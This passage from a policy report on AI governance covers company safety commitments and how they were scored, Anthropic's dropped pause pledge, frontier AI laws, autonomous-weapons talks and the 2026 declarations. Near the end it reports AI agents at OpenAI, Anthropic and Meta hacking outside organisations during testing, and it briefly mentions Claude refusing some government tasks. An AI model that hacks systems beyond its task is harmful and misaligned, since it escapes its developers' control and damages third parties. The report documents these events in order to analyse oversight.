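- report publicly on what they had done, and explain what part outsiders play in checking it.

Before the Paris summit, each company also had to publish a safety framework setting out its thresholds and procedures. Tech Monitor reported that Bengio welcomed the commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them.

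This deadline seems to have prompted many of the companies to publish. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon released their frameworks in the two weeks before the Paris summit, which is hard to explain without the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit opened, so the commitments cannot explain those. By December 2025 twelve companies had frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that tests AI models. Two of the twelve, Magic and Nvidia, had joined the commitments later. Six of the original 16 companies had not published a framework: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu still had none in mid-2026.

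### How researchers scored the companies

Three groups of researchers have scored companies on promises like these, each using different criteria. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on public evidence that they kept those commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses what companies commit to in their published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's index covers a wider range of topics, from safety tests to company structure.

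| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sample** | 16 companies | 12 frameworks | 9 companies |
| **Rubric** | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria | 37 indicators, graded by seven outside experts |
| **Highest** | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, 2.66 out of 4.3 |
| **Middle** | Median 50%, mean 53% | Median 18% | Median 0.88 |
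| **Lowest** | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, 0.33 |

These scores cannot be compared directly. Anthropic scored 80% in the White House study, where a company could earn a point with one suitable public document. It scored 34% in the study of frameworks, which used a standard drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That standard goes beyond what the companies promised in Seoul, so a low score does not prove that a company broke those promises.

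### The best-kept and worst-kept promises

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, keeping the original wording. Two researchers independently judged whether each company had met each indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest. Unclear wording in the commitments was one of the main causes of disagreement.

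The companies scored best on labelling AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%. But half of them made no models that produce audio or images and received most of these points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment. The average across the 26 indicators that don't concern labelling is about 47%.

All 16 companies also reported what their models could do. This was an easy promise to keep because such reports also advertise the product.

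The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, and none met all three indicators. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, and half of the companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the American institute.

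The pattern suggests that companies keep a promise more readily when customers can see the result or when the industry already has a standard. Six of the eight companies that made audio or image models helped run the main body that sets standards for labelling. Protecting weights is expensive, and customers hardly notice it. Secrecy may also have lowered the scores, because describing defences in detail could help thieves. But secrecy does not fully excuse the low scores, since at least one company had publicly confirmed each of the three security measures. The commitment also suited some companies badly because they mostly used models that others had developed.

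A high score may not show that a promise changed anything. The first seven companies to make the commitments averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that followed in September. Wang and colleagues think the first group's existing practices probably fitted the commitments better. Nobody had recorded what the companies were doing before July 2023, and the White House set up no system to monitor them afterwards. Some commitments were also worded too vaguely to test properly. Meta, for example, received a point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

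### What the safety frameworks leave open

Stelling and colleagues' study of safety frameworks found a similar problem in companies' emergency plans. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final decision. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measured their own risk against their competitors', so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its framework.

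Companies could have written better frameworks at the time. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The largest gap was in governance, where that company would have scored 75% and the median was 20%. Governance includes appointing a senior officer responsible for risk and having auditors check whether staff follow the rules. Other industries have done this for decades, so a lack of scientific knowledge does not explain the gap. Risk officers and auditors can also delay a product, which gives managers a reason not to appoint them.

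The Future of Life Institute published the newest assessment in July 2026, using evidence up to 3 June. Five of the nine companies had published frameworks, and Anthropic's received the best grade, a B minus. The expert reviewers found that no company had run controlled trials to measure how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm. Almost none had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had ended only after a period of broad use inside the company.

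Such a delay weakens the principle of care before release, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, came from a test environment. The principle misses such cases if people take "before release" to mean only "before customers get access".

The index may be biased, since one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own call for a ban on superintelligence. Outside experts assign the grades, but the institute selects the experts and assembles the evidence. The index also relies on companies' official reports being true, and its results reflect openness as well as safety. Even so, the index and the White House study both rank OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the three companies that disclose and do the most.

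### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul commitments. The policy required more dangerous models to have stricter protection against theft and misuse. The company also promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, which was one of the few promises by an AI company that would have been very expensive to keep.

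Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The Future of Life Institute found that the company had replaced binding promises with "recommendations for industry-wide safety", which it does not commit to following alone. Whether Anthropic would consider a pause now depends partly on its competitors, and if it lacks a significant lead over them, it no longer promises to stop. The new policy also provides for regular risk reports with outside review, and a public plan for improving safety.

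Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because less careful companies would continue and set the pace. This argument follows the logic of the race game, in which a company that holds back alone gets the worst result. In 2023 Anthropic had hoped its policy would encourage competitors to make similar promises and governments to pass laws, but it found that governments had moved slowly. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could provide some of the strictest safeguards alone.

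The index's reviewers were not persuaded, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their promises, and that OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. OpenAI added that provision in 2025, so Anthropic did not start the trend. But Anthropic's framework was the most detailed, and while its promise stood, critics could ask other companies why they had not promised the same.

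The reviewers object that conditional promises give every company an excuse to wait. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had said they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each made this conditional on other well-funded companies in several countries stopping at the same time, on terms that outsiders could verify. None offered to go first or specified what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

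Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would achieve little, but this is less convincing as a reason for dropping its promise, because it already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. At that time its models were far from the thresholds, so keeping the promise required almost no sacrifice. The case fits well with the sceptics' prediction that parties abandon promises when keeping them becomes inconvenient. Anthropic did at least publish the change and its reasons, whereas Stelling and colleagues found that other companies had weakened commitments without clear justification.

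It is less clear whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. In Seoul, the companies reserved the right to change their approach if they publicly explained why. Anthropic gave an explanation, so it can argue that it followed the agreed procedure. A critic can answer that a promise to stop has little value if a company can withdraw it by publishing an explanation, and no body exists to settle the disagreement.

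Anthropic continued to take some care without the promise. It restricted access to its Mythos model, which had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, and in June it publicly released a successor with more safeguards. These steps suggest that its concern about releasing dangerous models was real, but outsiders have less basis to predict what it will do next time.

### From pledges to law

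Stelling and colleagues identify two places where legislators, by contrast, have brought safety frameworks into law. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have had legal duties since August 2025. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers the use of models inside the company. A company that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

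| | Voluntary promise | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework** | Publish one before the Paris summit (Seoul) | Publish one (California); give one to the AI Office (EU code) |
| **Serious incidents** | Share information about risks (White House) | Report within 15 days (California), 72 hours (New York) or 2 to 15 days (EU code) |
| **Penalty** | None | Up to $1 million per violation of the company's own framework (California) |

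New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In both states, a company must report an incident within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. These rules could change how companies behave if they had not kept the voluntary version. When the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI about its policy on reporting incidents to governments, the company said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

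The European code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it has to comply with the Act in another way. Under the code, companies agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable by criteria they set in advance. This partly restores the promise that Anthropic dropped, although each company still makes the first judgement about its own models.

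A weakness of California's SB 53 is that companies write the frameworks they can be fined for breaking, which gives them an incentive to commit to less. Anthropic's new policy took effect less than two months after the law did. There is no evidence that the law prompted the change, and a $1 million fine is tiny compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model, but companies writing future frameworks will have the same incentive. Legislators could reduce it by setting more minimum requirements for a framework's contents, as the EU's code does.

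The voluntary promises probably influenced the form of these laws more than they caused them. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act two years before the White House commitments, and California's legislature had passed a stricter bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed. But when SB 53 passed in 2025, leading companies were already publishing frameworks, so they could hardly argue that writing one was impossible. This is some evidence against Floridi's worry that soft law replaces binding rules. The Seoul commitments had several of the features he looks for, including named companies, a deadline and a duty to report publicly.

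Governments can also control a release without any of these texts. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, the successor to Mythos, days after its release. According to the Future of Life Institute, the department used an export-control directive and cited national security.

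## Human control over weapons

Almost every government accepts that humans should control the use of force, but no treaty defines what that control requires. The question matters most for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. The person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Some autonomous weapons use no AI, and a drone is not autonomous in this sense if a remote pilot chooses its targets.

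### One drone under two formulas

Suppose an army sends a drone to search 400 square kilometres for mobile rocket launchers. The drone can circle for six hours, and it dives into the first vehicle that its software classifies as a launcher. The area contains 10 launchers and 1,000 civilian lorries. If the software recognises nine in ten launchers but mistakes one lorry in 100 for a launcher, it will flag 9 launchers and 10 lorries, so the drone is slightly more likely to hit a lorry than a launcher. If all but 20 of the lorries had left before the attack, the chance of hitting a lorry would be about 2%.

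The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials say the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander exercises judgment by studying traffic in the area, deciding that the risk to civilians is acceptable under the laws of war, and launching a drone, even if nobody sees the target before the drone hits it.

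Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 popularised in 2013. They disagree about details, but they usually mean that operators must understand how the weapon picks targets, know enough about where and when it will strike, and be able to stop it.

| How the army uses the drone | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Meaningful human control" |
|---|---|---|
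| An operator approves each strike | Permitted | Permitted, if the operator has the time and information to refuse |
| It searches one evacuated square kilometre for ten minutes, and an operator can call it off | Permitted | Probably permitted |
| It searches 400 square kilometres for six hours, out of contact | Permitted, if the commander judges the risk to civilians lawful | Not permitted |

China has suggested banning only a very narrow class of weapons, including those that nobody can stop after activation. A drone that can be recalled by radio would probably fall outside that ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those with unpredictable effects, and to restrict the rest.

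Diplomats at the UN weapons talks have tried to combine the two main formulas. According to Al-Monitor (2026), their draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". This wording includes both "judgment", the term the Americans prefer, and "control", the term campaigners prefer, but negotiators on both sides can still argue that the context favours their reading.

### Eleven principles and a shrinking list of endorsements

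The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a proposal. Experts began meeting informally on autonomous weapons in 2014. Governments set up a formal expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

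In November 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, including the United States, China and Russia, accepted 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. The principles state that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Armies should operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. The principles also call for "human-machine interaction" that keeps the use of weapons lawful, but do not specify how much interaction is needed or at what stage. An army could satisfy them by testing a drone carefully at the factory and naming an officer responsible for its launch.

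Governments that wanted to move faster took up the subject in other forums. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States presented its own Political Declaration on military AI, which it revised that November. Countries that endorse the declaration say they will review weapons for legality and have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, but it does not require a human to approve each attack. They also say they will test systems, train staff, and be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways.

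| Text | Who accepted it | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | All parties to the weapons convention | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 countries by late 2024 | Led | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
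| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Endorsements fell by almost half in 17 months, although in the norm life cycle they should increase after a tipping point. None of the three largest military powers was on the latest list. The A Coruña text was not much stricter than the Seoul one, so its content probably explains little of the fall. Relations between Washington and its allies had worsened, and governments were watching rivals use drones and AI in wars. At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the race game.

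### Support without the main producers

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) records the 2023 vote, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records the 2025 vote.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Main request | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
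| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report from the Secretary-General | For |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations in New York | For |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Finish a draft "with a view to future negotiations" | Against |
| October 2026, in committee | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiate rules | Against |

The October 2026 figures come from the Assembly's disarmament committee, where totals can differ from those in the full Assembly. In 2023, for instance, 164 countries supported the resolution in committee and 152 in the final vote. Still, support held up well as the requests became more demanding, which suggests that most governments wanted to do more than express general concern.

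But the countries that build the most advanced weapons either moved the other way or did not change their positions. Russia voted against all four resolutions. The United States supported the first two, though Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that the US fought to keep a mandate for treaty talks out of the second. China abstained in 2023, 2025 and 2026. French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde told Excélsior (*Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*) that China's ambiguity is calculated, because it favours a binding agreement only "when conditions have matured".

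Within the weapons convention, the number of governments supporting negotiations also rose from over 40 to over 70 during the expert group's March 2026 session, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. By September it was 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties.

The group finished its text by consensus that month. The text describes what an autonomous weapon is, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on weakening it. Negotiators removed references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A predictability requirement would have required the army using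 the drone to know roughly how many lorries the software would mistake for launchers. Without that requirement, an army could say its weapons are under human control while knowing little about the software's errors, though the laws of war would still require it to take precautions.

### The review conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the text. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating binding rules. The ICRC and campaigners wanted a result within a year, while the United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, and the parties reached a deal only after 4 a.m. on the last night.

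The deal gives the expert group two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The group's previous mandate, quoted in the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Governments have therefore moved from listing possible contents to drafting a text, but they have not agreed that it will be binding.

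Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement to extend talks a "significant achievement", while the ICRC said governments had missed an opportunity, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained, in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, that governments had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Nakamitsu is right that a two-year deadline is better than the five years the United States proposed. But Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and under the consensus rule the same governments can block a binding text in 2028.

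Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, without the states that object. Campaigners against land mines did this in the 1990s, after talks under the same convention produced only weak limits. But some European countries have recently withdrawn from the resulting Ottawa treaty because they fear Russia, and they would have a similar reason to avoid a ban on autonomous weapons.

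Verification would be difficult under either kind of agreement. An inspector can count mines, but a drone that needs an operator's approval may look identical to one that does not, and an army could switch between the two with a software update. Information about attacks often does not show how far a human was involved. Governments could require armies to record who approved each strike, for investigators to examine afterwards. The removal of "traceability" from the September text makes such a requirement less likely.

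### One sentence on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They set up no procedure and no body to check compliance, but it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement together. Only two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul text, which also called for human control over nuclear weapons.

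The two rivals could agree on this because, unlike the companies in the race game, neither had much to gain from breaking the promise. If China leaves nuclear decisions to humans, the United States gains little by letting software make that decision, and it risks a war started by an error. Presidents are also unlikely to want to give up that authority. The promise required no change, because both countries already reserved the decision for people.

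A government might abandon its promise of human control if it feared that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to transmit launch orders in that situation, although by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to act. Fear of losing the ability to retaliate is the strongest reason to automate, so the promise is most likely to fail in the kind of crisis when human control is most needed.

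The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information leaders rely on to make it. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and an AI warning system detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000. Over a million days, it would raise about one correct alarm and ten false ones, so an alarm would be right only about 9% of the time. A president who had been told that the system detects 99% of attacks, and who had ten minutes to respond, could easily think an attack was almost certain. If he then ordered a launch, both governments would still have kept their promise, because a human made the decision.

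In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. The Lima sentence does not require a person in his position. The United States, Britain and France made a broader pledge in 2022, to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. That pledge would cover at least some of the work of warning officers.

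Yet those three countries and Russia were among the nine that voted in December 2025 against a General Assembly resolution that demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until governments eliminate nuclear weapons. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. China did not vote against it. The basic idea was close to the three Western powers' own pledge, so they may have objected to the mention of disarmament, or to outsiders making demands about their command systems. A year later, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar appeal. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

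Neither the United States nor China would let the other inspect its nuclear command systems, and satellites cannot show whether a person or a program makes a decision. The two governments could tell each other which steps in a launch require a human, describe how they test warning software, and report false alarms. Each could also write the requirement for human control into its own law and let auditors check compliance. These measures are much weaker than inspections, but a promise to keep humans in control needs less verification than a promise not to race, because breaking it brings little benefit.

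In December 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. Trump and Xi do not appear to have repeated the Lima statement, but they agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. That dialogue would be an obvious place to reaffirm the statement and settle what "decision" covers.

### Anthropic against the Department of War

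In early 2026, Anthropic and the US government came into conflict over who decides how much human control over weapons is enough. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, had been using Anthropic's Claude models since March 2025 and signed a $200 million contract with the company that July. In September it asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

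On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept his department's terms, and the company refused. In March he formally designated it a supply chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work.

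Anthropic argued that current AI models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military should make operational decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him as saying that the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". In court, the company claimed that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety. It could also argue, more simply, that a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else without declaring the supplier a danger to national security.

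The department argued that officials who answer to a president and Congress should decide how the armed forces fight, not Anthropic, a private company that nobody elected. Officials were also concerned that commanders would not know before a battle whether their software would work. Claude had refused some tasks that government users requested, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation.

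Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down the supply chain risk designation under one of them. That law concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she found that openly enforcing contract terms in good faith did not qualify. The other law covers manipulation of a product by "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington held 2–1 that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's concern that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

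The exclusion under the second law therefore remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" against every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

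The department has a good argument for keeping Claude out of weapons whose operators cannot risk a refusal. The same concern seems a weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude to draft a report. The ruling also weakens a promising way for companies to keep their principles. Training a restriction into a model lets a company enforce it directly instead of relying on the customer to respect a contract, but the majority treated this ability as the source of the risk.

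Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, so its refusal passes the test of keeping to a principle against one's own interests. On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, the company's new safety policy took effect, dropping its old promise to pause. Its main reason for dropping the promise was that competitors would carry on regardless, and that reason applied equally to its limits on weapons. It may have kept those limits because it judged that its staff and customers cared more about them, or that refusing to supply a particular use was easier to sustain than halting its main business.

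A competitor, OpenAI, took its place within days of the refusal, announcing its own agreement with the department for classified work. OpenAI accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes, and the contract bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. That policy is the Pentagon's directive, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and can be revised by the department.

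## The declarations of autumn 2026

While Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over human control of weapons, AI companies were losing control of some of their own systems during tests. Governments and companies responded in the autumn of 2026 with four joint texts, a British proposal for a fifth, and a dialogue between the United States and China.

### The incidents and the calls to slow down

After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta revealed that their models had also hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), citing Axios, reports that by late September Anthropic and OpenAI alone were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The number does not show how many of these incidents harmed anyone.

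On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the company, put the chance of this above 10%. AI company employees also published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the speed of AI development.

Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it develops AI, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that both men thought development needed to slow down. The order of Amodei's steps fits the race game. A company gives up fairly little by letting evaluators in, even if its rivals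 refuse to, but it could lose its place in the market by slowing down alone.

In a second essay in November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators, and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He was asking lawmakers to require some of the measures he had asked companies to adopt voluntarily two months earlier.

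Two texts from 2025 had gone further. In the Global Call for AI Red Lines, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and capabilities of AI that nobody should permit. A month later, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. None of the governments' texts of autumn 2026 included the deadline or the ban.

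### Six responses in eleven weeks

| | Vision stated | Main duties | Who accepted it | Who is absent | Who checks | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September** | AI "under human direction, oversight and control" | Companies test models before release; governments share incident reports; UN members explore a new institution | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission endorsed it | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India; all companies | Nobody | Open to more endorsements |
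| **US–China dialogue, 25–26 September** | None in common; the two governments use different names | Hold talks; run a channel for AI incidents | United States and China | Everyone else | Nobody | Another exchange, due by November |
| **White House Accord, 29 September** | "A positive future for the American people and the world" | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | President Trump and six companies signed it | Microsoft, Amazon; all other governments | Auditors that the companies hire | Auditors by 31 December; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
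| **Paris Declaration, 9 November** | AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all" | A common framework for evaluation; ways to shut models down; channels for whistleblowers | Nine states and nine companies signed it | United States, China, Germany; Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | National authorities and outside evaluators, with no new body | No date |
| **Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November** | Humans in control and AI that benefits the public | Companies disclose risks, report incidents and accept independent assessment | Britain proposed it | No other government has accepted it yet | Independent experts, not yet specified | G20 summit, 27–28 November 2027 |
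| **Dumfries House Principles, 4 December** | Humanity as "the author of the human story" | Safe and honest AI; human decisions on life, liberty and care | Companies endorsed them | Meta and xAI, going by published guest lists | Nobody | Further discussion |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that accepted the Accord, the Paris Declaration and the Dumfries House Principles. No government accepted more than two of the six. The United States and China both accepted only the dialogue, which has no published standards for AI developers.

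### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, started the Call during the UN General Assembly in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains three requests. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including testing before deployment. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

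The leaders addressed most of these requests to others. No company endorsed the Call, and few of the leaders govern a country with a frontier developer. They asked for "mandatory" testing but didn't propose an authority that could penalise companies for skipping it, and without one the testing wouldn't be mandatory. Ursula von der Leyen was in a stronger position than most, because the European Commission, which she heads, already enforces the EU's AI Act.

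France did not join the Call at its launch, though reports have disagreed about this. The list that Stubb's office published on 21 September has 22 names, none of them French. Two belong to Finland's president and prime minister and one to von der Leyen, so the leaders came from 20 countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, perhaps by counting Finland twice, but agreed that France was missing a day later. The confusion may come from the Paris Declaration, in which France and others cited the Call as part of the groundwork for their own text.

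### The White House Accord

Eight days after the Call, Trump signed a one-page accord with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" in the accord's title is Trump's preferred name for AI. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to adopt the name, having complained that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake".

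The Accord starts from the premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
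- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.

The third layer resembles a financial audit, in which a company also pays the firm that audits it. But in a financial audit, the law sets the accounting rules, and a regulator can punish an auditor who ignores them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing. The Accord leaves the companies to develop standards together. If one company passes all 30 checks it agreed with its auditor, and another passes 36 of 40 harder checks, the first has the higher pass rate, but an outsider cannot tell which company is safer.

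Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, similarly objected that the Accord lets companies "define what counts as safety" (MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Trump described the Accord as "morally binding", but it sets no penalty for a breach. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta defended it as "a start" that the whole industry could accept (NDTV Profit, *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'*, 2026). The signatories acknowledged that turning the four layers into law might make sense as the technology develops.

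The Accord has since become more specific. The White House's AI task force adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December its members met the companies and set dates, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date.

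LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes these deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what happens to a company that misses them. The deadlines are still useful to critics. In September a company could say it was working towards an audit, but after 31 December journalists and members of Congress can ask for the auditor's name.

### Two names for one dialogue

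Trump and Xi met between the launch of the Call and the signing of the Accord. On 25 September the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and said both sides had agreed to that term. A day later the Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". It said it valued the US government's use of the other term but did not adopt it.

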